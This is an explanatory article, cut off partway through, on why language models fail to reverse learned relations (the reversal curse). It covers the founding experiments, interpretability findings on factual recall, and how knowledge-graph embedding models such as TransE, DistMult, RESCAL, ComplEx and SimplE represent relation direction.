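# How language models internally represent the direction of relations, and what it means for reliable knowledge

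## Facts, relation direction and the reversal test

People who learn that Tom's mother is Mary can usually say both who Tom's mother is and who Mary's son is. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often can answer only one of these questions. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model could learn a fact in one order and then do no better than chance when asked about it in the other order. The effect is now commonly called the reversal curse, though "reversal failure" describes it more plainly.

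Researchers still disagree about whether such a model has stored a one-way lookup from Tom to Mary, two separate lookups, or one relation that it can use in both directions. The difference matters in practice because correcting the model's answer about Tom may leave its old answer about Mary unchanged. Testing the model on questions about Tom may also reveal nothing about how it will answer when the question starts from Mary.

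### Triples, inverses and symmetry

The standard way to write such a fact is as a triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. The triple (Tom, mother, Mary) means "Tom's mother is Mary". A database of triples is called a knowledge graph. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), a specification for data on the web, depicts each triple as two nodes with an arrow from subject to object. A program that searches the graph can follow the arrow either way, so it can use the same triple to find Tom's mother, by starting at Tom, or Mary's children, by looking for "mother" arrows that end at Mary.

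Every relation has an inverse, which holds between the same two things in the opposite order. Mary is a parent of Tom exactly when Tom is a child of Mary, so "child of" is the inverse of "parent of". If r⁻¹ is the inverse of r, the triples (s, r, o) and (o, r⁻¹, s) carry the same information. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) begins its analysis from this equivalence. Everyday words don't always form exact inverses. "Son" is not the exact inverse of "mother", for example, because Mary's child could be a daughter. A question about Mary's child is also harder to score than one about Tom's mother, because Tom has one mother but Mary may have several children.

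Some relations are their own inverse. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019), a paper on representing knowledge graphs as vectors, defines a relation as symmetric if r(x, y) always implies r(y, x), and gives marriage as an example. A relation is asymmetric (the paper's word is "antisymmetric") if r(x, y) always rules out r(y, x), as with child and parent. Many relations are neither. For example, Ann may admire Bob whether or not Bob admires Ann.

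Reversal failure is usually summarized as a model trained on "A is B" failing on "B is A". This shorthand can mislead because it describes identity, which is symmetric, so swapping the two names gives another true sentence. Swapping the names in "Tom's mother is Mary" gives "Mary's mother is Tom", which is false. A correct reversal also has to change the relation word. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the shorthand as schematic and counts only reverse questions whose answer follows from the original fact.

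A forward question gives the subject and asks for the object, following the order in which the model learned the fact. A reverse question gives the object and asks for the subject. The training text determines the direction, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by defining the subject as whichever entity comes first in the source passage. For a model that had read only "Mary's son is Tom", "Who is Mary's son?" would be the forward question.

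### What happens inside the model

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for a given token at a given layer is a hidden state, or activation. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, set out the arithmetic of one layer, which in words is

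new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output.

Only attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, or feed-forward block, processes each token's vector separately, and earlier research suggests that much factual knowledge is stored in its weights. In an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the tokens before it, a token cannot attend to later ones. In "Tom's mother is Mary", information from "Tom" can therefore reach the hidden state at "Mary", but not the reverse. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

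Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside its attention and MLP blocks, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that when a name a always comes before a name b, training raises p(b | a), the probability of b given a, but the objective doesn't reward a better estimate of p(a | b). The second doesn't follow from the first under probability theory either, because "Tom's mother is Mary" and "Mary's son is Tom" are different strings of tokens. A model can assign a high probability to one and a low probability to the other without any mathematical inconsistency, even though asserting one and denying the other would be a contradiction in meaning.

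Researchers look for stored relations with two kinds of tools, probes and causal interventions. A probe is a small model, often a simple linear classifier, that learns to predict some property from hidden states, such as the identity of Tom's mother. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the language model uses it. Causal interventions test whether it does. In activation patching, researchers replace one hidden state with another, for instance from a run on a different sentence, and check whether the answer changes. Geva and colleagues used a related intervention on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. When they stopped the last token from attending to the tokens that name the subject, a few layers at a time, the probability of the correct answer dropped by as much as 60 percent. Information about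 the subject evidently reaches the answer through this attention.

### The founding experiments

Outsiders rarely know in which order a model's training data gave the parts of a real fact, so Berglund and colleagues used invented people. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and divided the facts into three groups of thirty. The first group always put the name before the description, and the second always put the description first. The third appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be reversed. With thirty paraphrases of every sentence, the training set came to 3,600 short documents. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on them (trained the finished model a little further) and then asked it about the people in wordings that were not in the training set.

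| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column shows the main result. The figures are for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. The 50 percent score looks low partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a long description than for a name.

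A model that scored zero could still have learned something, if finetuning had made the correct name more probable but not probable enough to be the model's answer. So the researchers also compared the probability that the model gave to the correct name with the probability it gave to a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference across twelve runs covering four model sizes, and in eleven of those runs the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. Finetuning had not detectably raised the probability of the correct name when the model was given the description.

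A smaller GPT-3 model trained on more data (40,000 documents) still scored zero in reverse. Changing the training settings or using Meta's Llama models also gave reverse results no better than chance. The effect also appeared in a further experiment, where the training text contained instructions to give a particular answer to a particular question instead of descriptions of people. Llama models followed more than 80 percent of the instructions that mentioned the question first, but under 7 percent of those that mentioned the answer first.

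Berglund and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on real celebrities, asking it for the parents of the thousand most popular on the film database IMDb. It succeeded 79 percent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of child and parent. When given the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded on 33 percent of those pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

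This result is the more famous of the two, but it is much weaker evidence. "The Reversal Curse" acknowledges that it does not test the effect directly, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and text about a celebrity's family presumably tends to start from the celebrity. The sample is also biased because it includes only pairs for which GPT-4 had correctly named the parent, which excludes any pair the model could recall only from the parent's side. A parent may also have several children, so the prompt asked for any child of the parent, and the researchers allowed ten attempts per question in case the model named a sibling. They did address the worry that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, by finding the same gap in Llama models without any such training.

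The experiment on invented people has held up better. Lv and colleagues repeated the name-first half of it on two Llama models and two GLM models, and all four scored zero in reverse after next-token training. GLM models can also be trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Trained this way on the same sentences, the two GLM models reached 74 and 88 percent in reverse. So the training method matters, and reversal failure is not a fixed property of neural networks. All of these models are old by now, but Calderon and colleagues tested 13 newer ones, including GPT-5, and found that they still struggle more with reverse questions than with direct ones.

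### Knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

The failure nearly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 without finetuning it on the facts. They put each sentence about an invented person into the prompt, added three worked examples, and asked for the reverse. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100 percent in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67 percent in one of them.

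Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a stricter comparison by using the same documents for prompting and finetuning. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original invented celebrities, having it choose between the right name and three wrong ones. With the whole training set in the prompt, the model scored almost perfectly. Finetuned on the same documents, it scored close to zero, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because it always chose names it had learned to produce as answers during training.

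Reversal can also fail without finetuning, which is a brief and rather artificial way to learn. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch. They set out four cases using the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", in which a model is asked either "Who did Plato teach?" or "Who taught Aristotle?", with or without the sentence in the prompt. They predicted failure only for "Who taught Aristotle?" without the sentence. The experiment used 1,000 made-up entities and 20 relations, each with its inverse. The models trained on 20,000 forward facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them, so they had ample evidence of how each relation reverses. They could recall the forward facts and reverse a relation stated in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals.

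Success with facts given in the prompt does not clearly show that a model can invert a relation. In the test by Berglund and colleagues, a model could find the matching description in the prompt and copy the name next to it. The 2025 study of Gemini included a harder case. Given that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to prefer "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the same sentence with "more", which it cannot do by copying. Having the facts in the prompt still beat finetuning there, but by a smaller margin, perhaps because the nonsense words interfered. Very small models can fail even when the fact is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a small model of the GPT-2 type that read "The son of Michael is John" and had trouble continuing "The father of John is". Large models can reverse relations given in the prompt, an ability that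 seems to develop with scale and training.

In another exception, Gemini answered some reverse questions above chance from its weights alone when the finetuning documents described a whole hierarchy of categories. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that it reached these answers indirectly. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may get to "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also learned that eagles have wings. A correct reverse answer therefore does not always mean that the model reversed the fact.

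### Three questions inside "directed or undirected?"

Asking whether models store relations as directed or undirected combines three questions that have separate answers.

Order sensitivity is a representation's ability to distinguish (s, r, o) from (o, r, s), such as "Mary is a parent of Tom" from "Tom is a parent of Mary". Reverse access is the model's ability to retrieve a stored fact starting from its object. An inverse operation is a single transformation that turns a relation into its inverse for every fact, including newly learned ones.

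| What the model has stored | Distinguishes the two orders? | Answers the reverse question? | Can reverse a new fact learned in one order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-way lookup | Yes | No | No |
| Two separate lookups | Yes | Yes | No |
| An undirected link | No | Finds the person, not the role | Finds the person, not the role |
| One relation readable from both ends | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reversal tests mostly measure whether a model can retrieve a fact in the reverse direction, and they can easily give the wrong impression of how the fact is stored. A model that has read a fact in both orders may answer the two questions from two unconnected entries, a possibility that *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) discusses. Its test results would look the same as those of a model with one shared entry until someone taught it a new fact in only one order or edited one of the entries.

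A model can also learn an inverse relation and still fail to retrieve a fact in the reverse direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) concludes from controlled training on knowledge-graph data that models do learn inverse relations, and that reversal fails because of the order of the training text. For example, suppose Tom is Mary's son and a model can turn "Mary's son" into "the male person whose mother is Mary". It still has to start its search from Mary, so it won't find the fact if it stored it under Tom.

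Order sensitivity gets the least attention, perhaps because reversal failure already makes models look too directed. But a model needs it to distinguish "Mary is a parent of Tom" from "Tom is a parent of Mary", exactly one of which is true. An undirected link between Tom and Mary would let the model get from Mary to Tom, but the stored relation would only be "is a parent or a child of". The model would therefore treat both statements alike and be wrong about one of them.

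Suppose Mary also has a mother, Ann, and a daughter, Eve. Undirected links connect Mary to Ann, Tom and Eve in the same way. Asked for Mary's mother, the model can rule out Tom, since mothers are women, but it can't distinguish Ann from Eve. Such a model might still do well on the invented celebrities, where a name and a description refer to the same person and any association between them is enough. To detect the problem, a test has to check whether the model rejects the false statement produced by swapping the names.

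Qi, Li and colleagues (2023) tested models for this kind of confusion in *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*. Their multiple-choice test, built from 17 relations and 1,240 triples, required models to match a relation to the text that expressed it and not to its converse. The three model families they tested often relied on shortcuts. The models date from 2023, and the test gave the relation in the prompt, so it reveals little about what the weights store. It does show that getting from one entity to the other and getting their roles right are separate abilities. For knowledge of an asymmetric relation to be reliable, the relation has to be both directed and reversible, so that a model asked about Mary can retrieve Tom and identify him as her child.

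These results have prompted four views of what models store. One is that a model stores each fact as a one-way lookup under its subject, which fits the path from subject to answer that Geva and colleagues traced. Calderon and colleagues think that the best models have stored nearly all the facts in question and can recognise them in either direction, but often fail to recall them when the question is reversed. Wang and Sun argue that a model represents an entity such as Mary differently when it reads her name as a subject than when it predicts her name as an answer, so it never connects the two directions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, find that a model can learn reversible relations under suitable training. Each of these relations behaves like a matrix, a grid of numbers, that gives the inverse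 relation when flipped across its diagonal.

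## How knowledge-graph embeddings represent direction

The idea that a relation is a matrix, and that flipping the matrix gives the inverse relation, is older than large language models. Knowledge-graph researchers have represented triples as vectors and matrices since at least 2011, and each of their designs treats direction differently. All but one can represent direction, but they differ in what is needed to read a relation backwards.

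### Scoring a triple

A knowledge graph, the database of triples described above, is never complete. It may record the city where John was born but not the country. Link prediction is the task of finding the missing triples from the existing ones.

A link-prediction model gives every entity a vector (its embedding) and every relation a vector or matrix. A formula combines them into a score, which should be high for true triples and low for false ones. To answer "Who is Mary a parent of?", the model tries every entity in the graph as the object and ranks them by score. To answer "Who is a parent of Tom?", it tries every entity as the subject. Training usually takes a true triple, replaces its subject or object with a random entity, and adjusts the vectors and matrices until the true triple scores higher than the altered one.

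Two benchmarks are common in this work. FB15K has about 15,000 entities and 1,345 relations from Freebase, a database of general facts. WN18 has about 41,000 entities and 18 relations from WordNet, a database of how words relate to each other. WN18's relations include "hypernym", which links a word to a more general one, and its inverse, "hyponym". The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a correct answer 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/10 for tenth, then averages these scores over all questions. It ignores other correct answers in the ranking, so placing Eve above Tom doesn't lower a model's score if both are Mary's children.

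The same small example works for all the models below. Mary is a parent of Tom, Mary's vector is (2, 1), and Tom's is (1, 2). These numbers are invented, and real models use vectors with hundreds of entries.

### TransE: a relation as a shift

TransE, from 2013, treats a relation as a step from one point to another. If the triple (s, r, o) is true, then adding the relation's vector to the subject's should land close to the object:

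s + r ≈ o, with score −‖s + r − o‖.

The double bars stand for distance, so the score improves as the predicted point gets closer to the target. In the example, "parent of" is the step from Mary to Tom, r = (−1, 1). Its inverse, −r = (1, −1), leads from Tom back to Mary. TransE also distinguishes "Mary is the parent of Tom" from "Tom is the parent of Mary", because adding r to Tom gives (0, 3), which misses Mary by twice the length of r.

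TransE represents symmetric relations poorly. If Ann is married to Bob and Bob to Ann, then Ann + r = Bob and Bob + r = Ann. Adding the two equations gives 2r = 0, so the step r has to be zero. Sun and colleagues point out that this pushes married people towards the same point. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) shows the effect in its per-relation results for WN18. On "similar to", a symmetric relation, TransE reached a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.244, while two other models scored a perfect 1.

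A parent with several children causes a different problem. If Mary is a parent of both Tom and Eve, a perfect fit would put Tom and Eve at the same point, because Mary + r is a single point. Kazemi and Poole (2018), in *SimplE Embedding for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, prove that in TransE and its more flexible variants, if John is also a parent of Tom, he must be a parent of Eve too. A perfect fit therefore cannot represent half-siblings. In practice the fit is only approximate, so the model distorts families with half-siblings instead of ruling them out.

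### DistMult: a relation without direction

DistMult multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, using the relation's vector w as a set of weights:

score = w₁s₁o₁ + w₂s₂o₂ + ...

Numbers can be multiplied in any order, so swapping s and o never changes the score. With the vectors above, "Mary is a parent of Tom" and "Tom is a parent of Mary" both score 2w₁ + 2w₂. If w is (3, 1), both score 8, and no other w would give them different scores. This formula expresses the undirected link from the previous section. It suits marriage but not parenthood. Giving "child of" its own vector doesn't help, because that relation can't have a direction either.

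Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst (2017), in *Knowledge Base Completion*, call DistMult's assumption that all relations are symmetric "clearly unrealistic". Yet DistMult did well when Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, compared it with a model that used a full matrix for each relation. It was clearly better on Freebase data and about as good on WordNet.

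Part of the explanation is that many relations connect different types of things. DistMult gives the same score to (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama), but nobody asks for the nationality of a country, so the mistake goes unnoticed. Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski (2018) estimate in *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion* that the symmetry could do harm on only 4 percent of the questions in the FB15K test set. The share is 60 percent on WN18, where nearly all entities are words and either word in a relation could plausibly go at either end.

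Even on WN18, DistMult scored 0.791 on "hypernym", a clearly directional relation. Lacroix and colleagues show how this can happen. Suppose a word has ten more specific words below it and one more general word above it. DistMult must produce the same ranking whether the query is for the words below or the word above. If it ranks the ten lower words first, it gets a perfect score on ten queries and puts the right answer to the eleventh in eleventh place. The mean reciprocal rank is still about 0.92. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the direction of a relation.

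### RESCAL: a relation as a matrix

RESCAL, which dates from 2011, lets every entry of the subject's vector interact with every entry of the object's. Its score is the bilinear score

sᵀ M o,

where M is a square matrix of weights for the relation. The small T stands for the transpose, which swaps rows and columns; here it only turns the subject's vector on its side so that the multiplication works. DistMult is the special case in which every entry of M off the main diagonal is zero.

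Let M for "parent of" have the rows (0, 3) and (−1, 0). Multiplying Mary's vector by M gives

(2×0 + 1×(−1), 2×3 + 1×0) = (−1, 6),

and multiplying this by Tom's vector gives (−1)×1 + 6×2 = 11. For the swapped statement, Tom's vector times M is (−2, 3), and multiplying that by Mary's vector gives −4 + 3 = −1. The true statement scores 11 and the false one −1, with the same two vectors that DistMult could not tell apart.

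The inverse relation is the transpose of M. A single number doesn't change when one transposes it, so

sᵀ M o = oᵀ Mᵀ s.

In the example, Mᵀ has the rows (0, −1) and (3, 0), and "Tom is a child of Mary" scores 11 under it, the same as "Mary is a parent of Tom" scores under M. The two scores match for every pair of vectors, so transposing a relation's matrix is an inverse operation in the strict sense. If the matrix for "child of" is the transpose of the matrix for "parent of", the model learns the reverse of every parent fact along with the fact itself.

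RESCAL does not enforce this, however. "Child of" has its own matrix, and whether that matrix is the transpose depends on the training data. With vectors of 200 entries, a full matrix also needs 40,000 weights per relation, compared with DistMult's 200. *A Non-commutative Bilinear Model for Answering Path Queries in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) identifies this as a cause of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and performs worse on new ones.

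### The part of the matrix that carries direction

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S, which stays the same when transposed, and an antisymmetric part A, which changes sign:

M = S + A, where S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and A = (M − Mᵀ)/2.

Swapping subject and object leaves the score from S alone and reverses the sign of the score from A. The two orders therefore score

sᵀ M o = sᵀ S o + sᵀ A o

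oᵀ M s = sᵀ S o − sᵀ A o

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

sᵀ M o − oᵀ M s = 2 sᵀ A o.

So the difference in score between "Mary is a parent of Tom" and "Tom is a parent of Mary" comes entirely from A. In the example, S has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and contributes 5 to both statements. A has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and contributes 6 to the true statement and −6 to the false one, which gives the earlier totals of 11 and −1. For a symmetric relation such as marriage, A must be zero, or at least contribute nothing for the pairs in question.

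The relation "parent of" needs S even though it is asymmetric. If Mary and Bob are unrelated, both orders are false and should score low, but A alone always gives the two orders opposite scores, so S is needed to push both below zero. Roughly speaking, S represents whether two people are parent and child, and A represents which one is the parent.

### ComplEx and RotatE: direction from complex numbers

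ComplEx, the model that Trouillon and colleagues proposed, keeps both parts of the matrix but uses far fewer weights. Its vectors contain complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi. The score is DistMult's sum of products with one change: the formula takes the conjugate of the object's vector, and keeps only the real part of the result (the part without i):

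score = Re(w₁s₁ō₁ + w₂s₂ō₂ + ...), where the bar marks the conjugate.

Conjugating only the object makes the order matter. If Mary is the complex number 2 + i, Tom is 1 + 2i, and the relation w is 1 + 2i, the true statement scores 10 and the swapped one scores −2. In real numbers, w becomes a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (−2, 1). The real part of w, 1, gives the symmetric part of this matrix, and the imaginary part, 2, gives the antisymmetric part. A relation is therefore symmetric if its weights are real and antisymmetric if they are purely imaginary. The inverse of a relation is its conjugate, which flips the sign of the imaginary part just as transposing a matrix flips the sign of its antisymmetric part, A.

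Trouillon and colleagues tested this on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation. DistMult learned only the symmetric one. TransE did badly, especially on the antisymmetric relation, and RESCAL quickly overfitted as its vectors gained dimensions. Only ComplEx succeeded on both. On WN18, it scored 0.953 on "hypernym", against 0.791 for DistMult and 0.446 for TransE, and it did no worse than they did on the symmetric relation "similar to".

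RotatE, the design of Sun and colleagues, also uses complex numbers but returns to TransE's idea of moving from subject to object. Instead of adding a step, it turns each entry of the subject's vector through an angle. Multiplying by a complex number of length 1 does exactly this, so if ∘ stands for multiplying entry by entry, the model wants

s ∘ r ≈ o, with score −‖s ∘ r − o‖.

Multiplying Mary's 2 + i by 0.8 + 0.6i rotates it by about 37 degrees and gives Tom's 1 + 2i. The inverse relation is the opposite rotation, which is again the conjugate, 0.8 − 0.6i. A symmetric relation can be a half turn, because two half turns lead back to the start. Two spouses can therefore be on opposite sides of the centre, whereas TransE pushes them to the same point.

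Sun and colleagues also checked whether a trained model had organised its relations this way. In a model with 500 entries per vector, trained on WN18, every angle for "similar to" was either zero or half a turn. The angles for "hypernym" and "hyponym" added up to zero or a full turn, so each relation undid the other. The two relations were not labelled as inverses, but the model could learn this from the many word pairs in WN18 that have both.

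A rotation still maps each subject to a single point, so a parent with several children remains hard to represent. On FB15K relations that link one subject to many objects, RotatE scored 0.611 when predicting the object, while ComplEx scored 0.661. RotatE scored higher on one-to-one relations, 0.872 to 0.826.

### CP and SimplE: two vectors for one person

All the models so far give Mary one vector, whichever side of the relation she is on. CP (canonical polyadic decomposition), a mathematical method from 1927 that researchers later applied to knowledge graphs, gives her two, one for when she is the subject and one for when she is the object. Its score is

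h₁v₁t₁ + h₂v₂t₂ + ...,

where h is the subject vector of one entity, t is the object vector of the other and v belongs to the relation. Direction is no problem here, since swapping Mary and Tom brings in two different vectors. The trouble is that the two vectors for the same person have nothing to do with each other. Training on "Mary is a parent of Tom" changes Mary's subject vector and Tom's object vector. Her object vector and his subject vector stay as they were.

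Kazemi and Poole illustrate the fault with two relations, one recording which people like a film and the other recording which actors appear in it. Films are objects in the first relation and subjects in the second. Who acts in a film surely affects who likes it, but CP stores what it learns about a film's cast and its fans in separate vectors, so neither helps with the other. In tests by Trouillon and colleagues, CP scored just 0.075 on WN18.

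CP can't simply flip a relation to represent its inverse. If we join each entity's two vectors end to end, CP becomes a bilinear model whose matrix M has weights only in its upper right quarter. Transposing M would move those weights to the lower left, where CP allows none. CP therefore has to learn the inverse relation separately, using each entity's other vector.

SimplE keeps CP's two vectors for each entity and fixes the fault by giving each relation a second vector for its inverse. It computes one CP score for "Mary is a parent of Tom" and another for "Tom is a child of Mary", then averages them. Every fact therefore trains both vectors of both entities, and swapping a relation's two vectors gives its inverse. In matrix terms, SimplE fills in the lower left quarter that CP leaves empty. It scored 0.942 on WN18.

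Kazemi and Poole then ran an experiment that comes close to a reversal test. They wrote rules for some of the WN18 relations, such as which are inverses of each other, and deleted the training triples that the rules made redundant, cutting about 141,000 triples to 36,000. When they built the rules into SimplE by forcing the relevant vectors to be equal, it scored 0.892. Without the rules, the same model scored 0.220 and ComplEx scored 0.208. Both designs can represent inverses, but with the redundant triples gone, they had too little evidence of which relations were inverses. A model that can represent an inverse still needs either a built-in rule or enough examples in both directions to learn it.

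One rule makes a relation antisymmetric by setting its second vector to the negative of the first, which leaves only the antisymmetric part of the matrix. This fits "older than", since one of any two people of different ages is the older. It is too strict for "parent of", since in most pairs neither person is the other's parent.

### Adding the reversed triples

Lacroix and colleagues used a simpler method that changes the training data instead of the model. For every relation r, they created a separate inverse relation r⁻¹, often called a reciprocal relation, and for every training triple (s, r, o), they added the reversed triple (o, r⁻¹, s). To answer "Who is a parent of Tom?", the model uses Tom as the subject of the reciprocal relation and ranks the possible objects, instead of trying every entity as the subject of the original relation.

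This raised CP's score from 0.20 to 0.95 on WN18 and from 0.46 to 0.86 on FB15K, level with ComplEx trained in the same way. Both benchmarks have a known flaw, which is that test answers can appear backwards in the training data. That doesn't fully explain the gain, because CP still rose from 0.12 to 0.47 on a version of WN18 without the inverse relations. Lacroix and colleagues say they have no strong theoretical explanation for such large gains. One likely reason is that every fact now trains both of an entity's vectors, as in SimplE.

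Another advantage of the method is that the database can list either "parent of" or "child of", because the model trains on both.

When CP is trained on reversed triples, it stores "Mary is the parent of Tom" and its reverse as two separate facts. The forward score uses Mary's subject vector, the vector for "parent of" and Tom's object vector. The reverse score uses Tom's subject vector, the vector for the reciprocal relation and Mary's object vector. The two scores share no parameters. They agree because the training data contained both triples, and changing the vectors behind one score would leave the other unchanged. ComplEx trained on reversed triples separates the two facts less, since both scores use the same vectors for Mary and Tom, but its two relation vectors can still be inconsistent with each other.

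### What each design would predict inside a language model

A language model has no fixed vector for each entity, because its hidden state at "Mary" depends on the words before it. The model also has to produce a name instead of trying every entity in a database. The formulas still give researchers specific patterns to look for in hidden states. Kim and colleagues fitted both shifts and bilinear scores to the hidden states of transformers they trained themselves. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses the bilinear score to study pretrained transformers. The table assumes that a model has learned "Mary is a parent of Tom" and that its hidden states behave like the vectors in one of these designs.

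| Design | "Tom is a parent of Mary" | A question that starts from Tom | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | Rejects it | Finds Mary as his parent | A constant shift from parents to children, and the opposite shift back |
| DistMult | Accepts it | Finds Mary, but not her role | A relation matrix with no antisymmetric part |
| RESCAL or ComplEx | Can reject it | Finds Mary as his parent, if the inverse is the transpose or conjugate | A matrix for "parent of" whose transpose also fits "child of" |
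| RotatE | Can reject it | Finds Mary as his parent | A rotation, and the opposite rotation for the inverse |
| CP | Can reject it | Fails, because the fact never trained Tom's subject vector | Unrelated vectors for the same name as subject and as answer |
| CP with reversed triples | Can reject it | Finds Mary only if training included the reversed fact | Two entries, of which one can change without the other |
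| SimplE | Can reject it | Finds Mary as his parent | Two vectors per name, both of which change with every new fact |

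## The view that facts are stored as one-way lookups

The simplest explanation of reversal failure is that a model stores "Tom's mother is Mary" only under Tom. A printed phone book has the same limitation: it is easy to find a number from a name, but finding a name from a number requires reading through the whole book. On this view, a model that starts from Mary has a similar problem, but it can't search through everything it has stored.

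Evidence for this view comes from experiments on how models recall facts and from research on what they learn when they see a fact in only one order.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues examined how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, and they found that recall usually takes three steps.

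In the first step, the early layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. The researchers observed this by converting the hidden state at that token into word probabilities, which the model itself does only after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Most of this information came from the MLP blocks. Switching off ten early MLP blocks in a row cut the share of related words by about 88 percent, while switching off attention blocks cut it by less than 30 percent.

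Next, information about the relation reaches the final position, where the model produces its answer. When the researchers blocked the final position from attending to the words outside the subject's name, the probability of the correct answer fell by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject's name had its largest effect in later layers, so information about the relation arrives before information about the subject.

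In the last step, attention selects the attribute that fits the relation. In 68 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention block sent the final position an update whose top-ranked word was the model's answer. In the subject's hidden state, that word ranked about 1,000th on average. Attention therefore doesn't simply copy the subject's most prominent attribute.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already found signs of the first step using causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran the model again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, which tended to make it lose the answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average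 of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for the attention outputs.

The same three steps could explain why a model fails to complete "Mary's son is". The early layers add what the model has stored about Mary, information from the word "son" reaches the final position, and attention extracts a matching attribute. If training never made Tom one of Mary's attributes, attention can't extract his name. This is an inference, because Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, not what happens inside a model when a reverse question fails.

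### What the causal mask does and doesn't explain

The causal mask prevents a token from attending to later tokens, so the hidden state at "Tom" is the same in "Tom's mother is" and "Tom's employer is". The early layers can't look up Tom's mother in particular, because the word "mother" comes later. They must retrieve a range of facts about Tom, from which later layers select the relevant one. The key, the vector the model uses to look something up, can therefore depend only on the subject and the text before it.

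In "The mother of Tom is", the relation comes first, so the hidden state at "Tom" can depend on it. Even so, Geva and colleagues found that information about the subject reached the final position in the same layers whether the relation came before or after the subject. Meng and colleagues built their keys by averaging over 50 short random texts placed before the subject, and the facts they inserted with these keys generalised well to new wordings. The key seems to depend much more on the subject than on the text before it.

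The mask alone doesn't prevent reverse recall. In "Mary's son is", Mary comes first, and the early layers could retrieve Tom as one of her attributes. They fail to because of how the model learned the fact. When a model trains on "Tom's mother is Mary", the prediction of "Mary" depends on the hidden state at "Tom", so training adjusts the weights that produce it. The hidden state at "Mary" affects only the predictions of later words. It can contain information about Tom while the model processes this sentence, but training on it doesn't teach the model to retrieve Tom the next time Mary's name appears.

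Berglund and colleagues suggest much the same explanation and call the weight update "myopic". They also note that this explanation doesn't rule out a model learning to store facts symmetrically in general.

A comparison with masked diffusion models supports the point about keys. These models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, and their tokens can attend in both directions. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) applied causal tracing to one such model, LLaDA-8B, in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*. They found that its first attention layer combines the subject with the words for the relation, and that the next few MLP blocks use this combination to look up the fact. When they hid the subject and left the object visible, the object played the same role. The key can therefore combine the relation with either entity. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the attention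 mask from that of training, because diffusion models are also trained to predict the subject from the object.

### A one-way memory in miniature

A single matrix is enough to show how a memory can work in only one direction. Let Tom be the vector (1, 0) and Mary the vector (0, 1). Unlike the vectors in the previous section, these two are orthogonal, which means that multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. To store the fact, multiply Mary's vector, written as a column, by Tom's, written as a row:

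W = Mary Tomᵀ, a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0).

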